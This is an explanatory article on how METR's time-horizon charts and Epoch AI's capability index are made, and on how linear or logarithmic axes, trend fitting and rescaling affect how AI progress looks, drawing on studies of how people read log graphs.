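# Axis scaling and extrapolation of AI capability trend lines

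## How an AI capability trend chart is made

An AI capability trend chart plots a measure of what AI models can do against their release dates and adds a line through the points. Researchers use these charts to judge how fast AI is improving, and forecasters extend the line to estimate when models will reach a given level of skill. Two of the best-known charts come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. METR charts the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI charts the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score per model that it estimates from results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests.

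On an evenly spaced axis, the ECI rises in a roughly straight line from 2023 to early 2026, while the time horizon stays near the bottom and then rises steeply. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, with a fairly even climb between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On an axis that runs up to 12 hours, GPT-4 sits less than one percent of the way up and o1 less than six percent, while the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 take up three quarters of the height.

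Two charts of the same years and largely the same models look so different mostly because each organisation has its own way of turning test results into a number. This scoring is the first of six steps in making any chart of this kind: scoring the models, keeping the ones that set records, placing them by release date, choosing the axes, fitting a curve, and extending it.

### Scoring by human working time

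A single benchmark makes a poor trend line because models soon get nearly everything right (the benchmark "saturates"), and scores on the harder test that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no benchmark had questions both easy enough to measure GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough to challenge a model from 2025. METR worked around this by combining three sets of tasks and rating every task by how long it takes a person.

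*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original suite of 170 tasks. The shortest are the 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks from the HCAST collection, which take from 1 minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute example is writing a script that converts data from one format to another. The other 7, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and used the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR used researchers' estimates instead.

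Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this equation to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to one half. A logarithm is the exponent that turns a fixed base into a given number. With base 2, the logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Since log h − log t equals log(h/t), it depends only on how many times longer *h* is than *t*.

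Take an invented model with a horizon of one hour and β = 0.7, with logarithms to base 2.

| Human time for the task | log h − log t | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 33% |
| 4 hours | −2 | 20% |

The same curve gives the model's 80% time horizon, about 15 minutes, which is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

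The equation estimates log h, which METR then converts into a horizon in minutes. The logarithm is therefore part of the measurement before anyone draws an axis, and using it means assuming that going from a 1-minute task to a 2-minute task lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from 4 hours to 8. The data support this fairly well. When Kwa and colleagues compared average success with the logarithm of human time, R² was about 0.8. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line explains, and 1 would be a perfect fit.) But success rates jump at the border between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST ones, and a smooth curve doesn't capture that.

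People often misread the unit. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long a model can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the job, who can be much slower than an experienced worker. When METR timed people on fixes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

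The choice of tasks affects the trend too. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in a version named Time Horizon 1.1, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (only 5 of the 31 have measured human times). On the new suite GPT-5 went up by 55%, to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 went down by 57%, to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time, meaning the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles, fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023. The two sets of models were not quite identical, but METR put the change down to lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models, and thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. (These figures predate a correction to the fitting procedure in March 2026.)

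The suite has too few tasks that are hard enough for the most capable models. METR can set an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next capability update, came out on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

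### Scoring by many benchmarks

Epoch does without human times. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and infers the difficulty of each from the models' own results. If one model scores 80% on benchmark A and 30% on benchmark B, then B is probably the harder of the two, and Epoch can now compare a second model that has only taken A with a third that has only taken B. With enough overlaps of this kind, all 41 tests join up into one scale. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Its equation is:

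score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming and has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% and 72%. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same jump in percentage score can represent very different amounts of progress. The S-shape is a modelling choice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, defends it on the ground that benchmark scores tend to follow roughly such a curve as computing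 power grows and as time passes.

This equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 100 to every *C* and *D* leaves their differences, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore sets the zero point and unit by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the ratio of these two numbers doesn't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

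Statisticians call a scale *ordinal* if only the order of its values has meaning, as with finishing places in a race. On an *interval* scale, equal gaps represent equal amounts of the thing measured, but the zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be twice another. Epoch AI intends the ECI as an interval scale and says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. How far this holds depends on the modelling assumptions and is open to dispute. Time horizons are measured in minutes, which form a ratio scale. A two-hour horizon is therefore twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but a model with the longer horizon is not necessarily twice as able.

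Comparing the two equations explains most of the difference between the two charts. *C* corresponds to log h, and *D* to log t, though the match is imperfect (METR gives each model its own slope, for example, while Epoch gives one to each benchmark). The ECI is therefore already something like a logarithm, whereas METR converts its logarithm back into hours. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. If a model at 130 has a horizon of 15 minutes and its successors rise 5 points at a time, their horizons will be 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours and, at an ECI of 150, 4 hours. The four steps are equal in ECI points, but on a linear axis in minutes the last one makes up more than half of the rise. The 5-point rule is rough and does not establish that the two measures show the same pace of progress, but it is enough to explain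 why one chart is nearly straight and the other curves sharply upward.

### From scores to a trend line

After collecting scores, the chart-maker decides which models to include. The usual rule is to include a model only if it beat every earlier release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this "SOTA on release", where SOTA means state of the art. Without the rule, small, cheap models would pull the line down, and the chart would show less clearly how far the best systems have advanced. In METR's January 2026 table, OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes and Claude Opus 4, released a month later, has one of 101 minutes, so Opus 4 is left out of the trend. However, the rule is more likely to keep a model that scored too high by chance than one that scored too low.

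METR defines a model's release date as the day its developer first announced it to the public. A few old models are no longer available to test. For GPT-3, METR tested a later model that OpenAI describes as equivalent and plotted the result at GPT-3's original release date.

The next step is to choose a scale for each axis. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 11 to 12. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 6 to 12. The well-known version of METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which the points fall close to a straight line. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in a feature carried by The Indian Express that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line".

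METR fits the line by *least squares*, which picks the straight line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. The vertical axis shows log h, so the slope gives doublings per unit of time. Kwa and colleagues found one doubling every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. The two end points alone give a rough check. In that paper, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or 11.7 doublings. The two releases are about 2,250 days apart, which gives about 193 days per doubling. The fitted doubling time is longer because least squares also uses all the models in between, and o3 lies above the line.

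The 207-day estimate has a 95% *confidence interval* of 166 to 240 days. If the whole study could be repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. METR calculates the interval by drawing tasks and runs at random from its own data 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. Epoch instead reports 90% *credible intervals* for the ECI, which contain the true value with 90% probability, given the data and the model's assumptions. Intervals for single models can be very wide; Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The slope is more certain than any single point because the errors are correlated across models. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the line shifts up with little change in slope.

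Extending the line is the easiest step, but also the hardest to justify. Kwa and colleagues extended theirs to a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of human work, and got a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval accounts for noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models, and for a few settings of the fit. It leaves out the chance that the trend changes, and the chance that tidy test tasks are a poor guide to real work, which they considered the larger part of their uncertainty.

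## What a straight line means on linear and logarithmic axes

Kwa and colleagues could extrapolate METR's trend by extending a straight line because the points lay close to one. A straight line's implications for the future depend on the axes. On two linear axes, it means that a quantity grows by the same amount every year. If the vertical axis is logarithmic instead, the quantity grows by the same factor every year. The line has a different meaning again when the horizontal axis is logarithmic.

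### Four pairs of axes, four laws

| Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Law behind a straight line | What the slope means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Linear growth: y = a + bt | Amount added per unit of time |
| Linear | Log | Exponential growth: y = a · 2^(t/d) | Doublings per unit of time |
| Log | Linear | Logarithmic returns: y = a + b log₁₀ x | Amount added for each tenfold rise in x |
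| Log | Log | Power law: y = a · x^k | The exponent k |

In these formulas, *t* is time, *x* is some other quantity such as cost, and *a* is the value of *y* when *t* = 0 or *x* = 1.

Epoch's chart of the ECI shows roughly linear growth. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, *b* is about 17 points a year, so extending the line adds another 17 points for the next year. A percentage score can't follow such a line for long. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Lee gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The first two scores imply a gain of about 14 points a year, which would have brought the score to 100% in 2024. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%, and the scores levelled off below it.

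A straight line on METR's chart means exponential growth. Taking logarithms of both sides of y = a · 2^(t/d) gives log₂ y = log₂ a + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d, where *d* is the doubling time. METR's original estimate of 207 days equals 1.76 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 3.4 a year. Using base-10 logarithms would change the value of the slope, but the line would still be straight.

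When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it published charts plotting accuracy on a mathematics competition against computing power on a logarithmic axis. A hypothetical model that gains 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power would follow a straight line on such a chart. But each 10-point gain would take ten times as much additional computing power as the one before. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 more units, and the next 10 points take another 90.

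Power laws appear in the scaling-law charts that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. These charts plot a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, against the computing power used to train it, with both axes logarithmic. The exponent is about −0.05, so ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power (2^20). A reader can therefore learn little from the steepness of a line on a log-log chart without checking how many powers of ten each axis covers.

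### One series on two axes

Take a quantity that doubles every year and goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

| Value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height on a linear axis from 0 to 16 | 6% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Height on a log axis from 1 to 16 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

On the linear axis, the last doubling takes up half the height, and the first three values are squeezed into the bottom quarter. Readers can easily see that the last year added far more than the first, but will find it hard to tell whether the growth rate changed early on. On the log axis, every doubling has the same height, so the constant growth rate is obvious, but the 8 units added in the last year look no bigger than the 1 unit added in the first.

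If the last value is 12 instead of 16, the quantity gains 4 in the final year, as it did the year before. On the linear axis, the last two steps are equally tall and growth looks steady. On the log axis, the last step is only 58% as tall as the previous one, so the line bends down. Both plots are correct, because the linear axis shows the yearly gain, which stayed at 4, and the log axis shows the yearly growth factor, which fell from 2 to 1.5.

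Exponential growth on a linear axis also seems to have a "knee", a date at which it takes off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis points out that the knee moves whenever someone changes the vertical scale, and that it vanishes on a log axis. When the doubling series is plotted up to 16, growth seems to take off around 8. Four years later the quantity has reached 256, the axis has to be sixteen times as tall, and 16 now sits on the flat part of the curve, 6% of the way up.

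A log axis makes it easy to forget how big the numbers are. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Ray Kurzweil (2006), an inventor and futurist who relies heavily on log charts, gives the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its growth from 10 million to 80 million ten years later had the same slope on a log chart but a much larger effect on the world.

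Uncertainty also looks smaller on a log axis. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 covers 92% of the height of a linear axis that ends at 66 hours, but only 22% of a log axis that runs from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 66 hours. A log axis also makes gentle bends easy to miss. Kurzweil drew a straight band through the output of the US economy on a log axis and pointed to the high correlation. Modis objected that the band was wide enough to cover a slight downward curve, and that an S-curve had about a third of the chi-square, a standard measure of misfit (1,112 against 3,250). Some of that improvement is automatic, since an S-curve has one more adjustable parameter than an exponential.

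### Kurzweil's countdown chart

All the time trends so far have a linear time axis. Kurzweil used a logarithmic one in some versions of "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The singularity is his name for a profound transformation of human capability, which he expected in 2045. In the log-log versions of the chart, the horizontal axis gives the number of years between a milestone and the present, and the vertical axis gives the number of years from that milestone to the next. The milestones run from the formation of the galaxy and the origin of life to agriculture, the telephone and the computer. They fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that change has been speeding up for billions of years.

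A list-maker's habits could produce the same line. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) starts from the fact that people care less about events the longer ago they happened. Someone living in 1600 might have listed as many earth-shattering events for the sixteenth century as we would for the twentieth, but a modern list-maker reduces the sixteenth to "the Reformation". A list-maker who wants to cover all of history and still include recent events might therefore pick one event for each power of ten in years before the present.

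| Years before the present | Years until the next event |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |

In each row the gap is 90% of the time before the present. More generally, spacing events evenly on a log timeline means that each date is *r* times as far back as the one after it. If an event happened *t* years ago, the next happened *t/r* years ago, and the gap between them is:

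t − t/r = (1 − 1/r) t

Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log t + log(1 − 1/r), a straight line with a slope of 1. The calculation uses only a rule for choosing events and no information about the pace of history.

The post checks a list of milestones that Modis compiled and Kurzweil used for one version of his chart. A straight line relating the gap between milestones to the time before the present had an R² of 0.7. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since real acceleration could give the same proportionality. The post also attributes part of the pattern to population growth but leaves open how much.

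Log-log axes make a straight line even easier to get. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) notes that doubling or halving a value barely moves a point on a log-log chart. If the axis runs from 10 years to 10 billion, doubling a date shifts the point by about 3% of the axis's length. The points also can't lie above the diagonal, because the next milestone on the list has already happened, so the gap between a milestone and the next can't be longer than the time from the first one to the present.

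To address the suspicion that he had picked events to suit his argument, Kurzweil plotted milestones from 15 other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they also fell near a straight line. This is good evidence that he didn't rig his list, but much weaker evidence against a bias common to the list-makers, all of whom were writing for modern readers.

Kevin Drum raised a different problem in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before his book came out, so Drum extended it to August 2005. On the extended line, major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a log time axis. In his 2006 response he added that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis and the forecaster has checked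 that the growth won't run into a limit. He meant the log-log chart to show only that change had accelerated in the past.

He is right about extending the line. As *t* approaches zero, so does the gap between events, and events become infinitely frequent at whatever moment the chart-maker counts back from. Kevin Kelly's main criticism in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* is that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. But Kurzweil's defence doesn't help against the selection problem, because a list weighted towards recent events would show past acceleration even if there had been none.

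Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, tries to avoid fixing the end point in advance. He takes Modis's list, turns the gaps into a rate of milestones per year, and lets the fit choose the date at which the rate becomes infinite. The result is:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. Its curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date, as an exponential never does. An exponential is straight on a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, while a hyperbola is straight when both the rate and the time left until the end date are on log axes. So even if the acceleration is real, a straight line on Kurzweil's log-log chart doesn't support his description of it as exponential.

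Korotayev's formula also shows how much depends on where the countdown ends. For 2005 it gives one milestone every 12 years, while Drum's figure is one a week, mostly because the two countdowns end 24 years apart.

The fit has an R² of 0.999, and Korotayev treats the pattern as real, though he expects change to slow after the end date, not explode. The high R² is less impressive than it looks, because the data span so many powers of ten that even a large error is small compared with the total variation. A list weighted towards recent events would also tend to give an end date near the compiler's time. Modis, who compiled the list, doesn't accept Kurzweil's reading of it either. He calculated that an exponential pattern would require more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, and in 2012 he thought such events were already overdue.

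METR and Epoch plot release dates on a linear time axis, so their trend lines don't have a built-in end point at the present. They do select models, but by a rule based on scores rather than on how memorable a model seems in hindsight.

### Which axis do people misread?

Some readers blame log axes for making AI progress look faster than it is. One of them, commenting on Gary Marcus's article about METR's chart, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, claims that linear progress looks exponential on a log scale, and that a linear axis would show steady gains instead of METR's alarming curve. Marcus himself objects to the 50% success bar and to the assumption that the doubling will go on indefinitely.

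That complaint has the axes reversed. A series that goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 bends downward on a log axis, because each step is a smaller percentage increase than the last. METR's time horizons look more dramatic on a linear axis. A better complaint is that many people can't read log axes. Researchers have tested this several times, mostly with charts of epidemics. None of the experiments below used charts of AI.

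Wagenaar and Sagaria reported in 1975 that people grossly underestimate exponential growth. Later researchers found the same whether the growth was shown in numbers, graphs or displays without figures, according to *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021). Psychologists call this *exponential growth bias*. People expect the growth to speed up, but by too little, and they are overconfident in their answers. The error can be huge. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 reaches 512 after five more doublings, while someone who keeps adding the last increase of 8 gets to 56.

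Hutzler and colleagues tested whether a log axis reduces the bias. In April 2020 they recruited 122 volunteers through social media, explained log scales to them, showed them 20 charts of the first 20 days of an invented epidemic, and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. The charts varied in average daily growth rate (31% to 38%), vertical axis type (linear or log), and axis maximum (1,000 or 10,000 cases). People underestimated more on linear axes. Their estimates on log axes were about right at 31% growth and still better than on linear axes at 34%. At higher rates the advantage mostly disappeared, although estimates were clearly worst on linear axes that went up to 10,000. The higher maximum flattened the early curve, so people missed how fast it was growing. On log axes the maximum made no difference.

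Log axes did much worse in the largest of these comprehension experiments. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the country's total COVID-19 deaths up to April 18, 2020. Half saw a linear axis and half a log axis. They had to say whether deaths had increased more from March 31 to April 6 or from April 6 to April 12. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, report that 84% answered correctly with the linear axis and 41% with the log axis, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Many people must have seen the curve flatten and concluded that fewer people were dying. On a similar question about an invented disease, the regression results imply that about 92% of the linear group and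 10% of the log group were right. Both groups were about equally confident.

The log group also made worse forecasts. On average, it predicted 71,250 total deaths a week later, compared with 63,429 in the linear group and an actual total of 54,256. This seems to contradict Hutzler and colleagues, but the data were different. Their invented epidemic kept growing at more than 20% a day, the kind of growth that people with exponential growth bias underestimate. Growth in the real death toll was slowing, and both groups guessed too high. Romano and colleagues suggest that the large number at the top of the log axis raised people's guesses. Hutzler and colleagues' briefing on log scales may also have mattered, although Romano and colleagues explained the scales to their participants too.

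A reader of their article fairly objected that the comprehension questions asked about change over a single week, which a linear axis makes easy to see. The log chart also had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000. Questions about whether the growth rate had fallen might have favoured the log axis, and the researchers agreed they couldn't rule this out.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested this idea directly by asking people both to describe a chart and to make predictions from it. They randomly gave 95 students at two universities in Vilnius either a linear or a log chart of invented COVID-19 cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. These are the shares who answered correctly:

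| Task | Linear axis | Log axis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the number of new cases on a given day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which period daily cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

Students did worse with the log axis on every description task but much better at recognising which countries shared a growth pattern. On the log axis, the Czech curve ran parallel to the Spanish one, a few days behind, while on the linear axis it still looked low and flat, like the curve for Finland's much smaller outbreak. The students also had to forecast the number of Czech cases on day 10 (the correct answer was 640). With the linear axis, their guesses were too low on average, at 282 for language students and 414 for computer science students, while with the log axis students guessed too high.

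The most common error in reading values was treating the log axis as linear. Many students read a point halfway between the labels 100 and 1,000 as 500. The correct value is about 300, because a halfway point on a log axis is the same factor away from both labels. Readers of METR's chart can make the same mistake. The point halfway between 1 minute and 1 hour is a little under 8 minutes, so someone who reads it as half an hour overestimates the model's time horizon by a factor of about four.

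Before any instruction, the computer science students did no better overall than the language students, although they were more confident. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then showed everyone two slides of explanation and repeated the questions. Among students with the log chart, correct answers to the halfway-point question rose from 35% to 89% for computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% for language students. The second set of charts had extra labels and gridlines, which may explain some of the improvement.

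Scientists who work with log charts also misread them. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and got 988 responses, 623 of them complete. They randomly assigned each person to see charts with either two linear axes or two log axes. On their overall measure, 93% interpreted the linear charts correctly and 56% the log-log ones. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%. The survey did not include charts with only one log axis, according to the team's own account, *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation*, so the result bears more directly on scaling-law charts than on METR's. About 8,000 people received the survey link, and those who replied may not be typical.

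Misreading a chart doesn't necessarily change people's opinions. Romano and colleagues reported that the linear group was more worried about the health crisis and had different views on closing businesses, wearing masks and paying a tax to fund them. But the difference in worry was weak when they simply compared the two groups, and the differences in policy views appeared only after they adjusted for other variables. Those variables included the comprehension answers, which the choice of axis had changed, and adjusting for something the treatment affects can create spurious differences. They cite a study by Ryan and Evers, done a week after theirs, which also found an effect on policy preferences.

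In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) split 2,500 Canadians into groups that saw a linear chart, a log chart or no chart. They then asked how strongly people supported the stay-at-home order and when they expected people to return to work. The answers were essentially the same in all three groups. More than half of the respondents gave the order 10 out of 10, which left little room for a chart to raise support. The researchers didn't test whether people understood the charts, and they warned that the result might not hold elsewhere, because Canadians had either made up their minds or already seen plenty of both kinds of chart.

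## Why acceleration depends on the vertical scale

Even a reader who understands every axis may be unable to tell whether AI progress is speeding up. Progress accelerates on a given scale if each period's gain is larger than the last, and the size of a gain depends on what the chart measures. METR could plot minutes of human work, doublings of those minutes, or failures per minute. The models would rank in the same order on all three scales, but the curves would have different shapes.

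### How relabelling scores bends a curve

Let *f*(*t*) be the best score at time *t*, and let *g* be a rule that turns each score into a new one. The rule is an *order-preserving transformation* if higher scores always become higher new scores. Taking logarithms and squaring are both examples when all the scores are positive. The new curve is *y* = *g*(*f*(*t*)).

One prime mark stands for a rate of change, and two for the rate at which that rate changes. So y'' is positive where the new curve accelerates and negative where it slows down. The chain rule of calculus gives y' = g'(f) · f', and differentiating again gives:

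y'' = g''(f) · f'² + g'(f) · f''

The term g'(f) · f'' has the same sign as the original curve's acceleration, f'', because g' is positive for the rules considered here. The term g''(f) · f'² is the acceleration that the relabelling adds. It has the same sign as g'', which is negative for any rule that compresses high scores, as a logarithm does. If the compression is strong enough, a curve that accelerated on the old scale decelerates on the new one, even though the models' ranking is unchanged.

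An accelerating curve still accelerates after a relabelling g(x) = mx + c with positive *m*, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because g'' = 0 and y'' = m · f''. An interval scale allows only relabellings of this kind, so it makes sense to talk about acceleration on one. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that preserves order, and one of these always turns a rising curve into a straight line. It replaces each score with the date on which a model first reached it, which gives y = t. Another relabelling can turn that line into any other rising curve.

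Time lags do not depend on the vertical scale, because they are measured along the horizontal axis. If one company's models reach a given score eight months after another's, the lag is eight months on every scale.

### Minutes, doublings and failure rates

Suppose four models come out at equal intervals, with time horizons of 60, 120, 240 and 480 minutes. A scale based on failure rates needs a theory of how models fail. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance a *hazard rate*. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

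P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

As in METR's equation, *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% time horizon, which acts here as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks succeeds at 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The hazard rate is ln 2/*h*, or about 0.693/*h*.

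| Scale | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in minutes | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 | Accelerates |
| Doublings since model 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Steady |
| Failure rate per minute | 1.16% | 0.58% | 0.29% | 0.14% | Slows down |

The formula for y'' confirms the middle row. With t measured in release intervals, f = 60 · 2^t, so f' = f ln 2 and f'' = f (ln 2)². For g = log₂, g' = 1/(f ln 2) and g'' = −1/(f² ln 2). The two terms of y'' are −ln 2 and +ln 2, so y'' = 0.

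Lower is better in the bottom row, where the improvements are 0.58, 0.29 and 0.14 percentage points. Fuel economy works the same way. Going from 20 to 40 miles per gallon saves half as much fuel over a given distance as going from 10 to 20, although the rise in miles per gallon is twice as large.

The choice of scale also changes the forecast. If the last gain repeats, the fifth model has a horizon of 720 minutes on the scale of minutes and 960 on the scale of doublings. On the failure-rate scale, another fall of 0.14 points brings the rate to zero, which makes the horizon infinite. Progress seems to be slowing on the failure-rate scale, but that scale gives the most extreme forecast because a straight-line extrapolation leaves out the slowdown.

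Ord no longer thinks that the hazard rate is constant, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he accepts Gus Hamilton's finding that it falls during a task. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, *k*. The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1. For every AI model, *k* was significantly below 1, and for most it was near 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37.

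The example still holds with *k* at 0.6. Doubling the horizon then cuts the hazard rate (the failure rate at any given point in a task) by about a third instead of a half, so each fall is still smaller than the last. Ord first claimed, in the version of his 2025 paper on Forethought's website, that cutting the hazard rate by some factor lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. That is true only if the hazard rate is constant. With *k* at 0.6, halving the hazard rate makes the horizon about 3.2 times as long.

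### Percentages on a benchmark

Most charts of AI progress show the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) compares these scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror. A typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, and the designers' selection stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. If they include many tasks of similar difficulty, a small improvement can enable a model to solve all of them at once.

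The four invented models show how much the choice of tasks can matter. Under Ord's original model, they would get the following scores on a benchmark of only one-hour tasks and on another of only eight-hour tasks.

| Benchmark | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tasks | 50% | 71% | 84% | 92% |
| Eight-hour tasks | 0.4% | 6% | 25% | 50% |

Gains on the one-hour tasks shrink from 21 points to 13 and then 8, so AI seems to be approaching a limit. Gains on the eight-hour tasks grow from 6 points to 19 and then 25. A benchmark that mixed the two could produce almost any curve in between.

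Real benchmarks are harder to interpret because nobody knows how their tasks relate to the ability people care about. Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, whose first three tiers have 300 difficult mathematics problems. A 20-point jump means a model has solved 60 more of them. Perhaps a new training method has made it much better at mathematics, or perhaps the 60 problems were similar and all required one skill that the model had lacked. Someone has to look at which problems the model solved to find out, because the score would be the same in either case.

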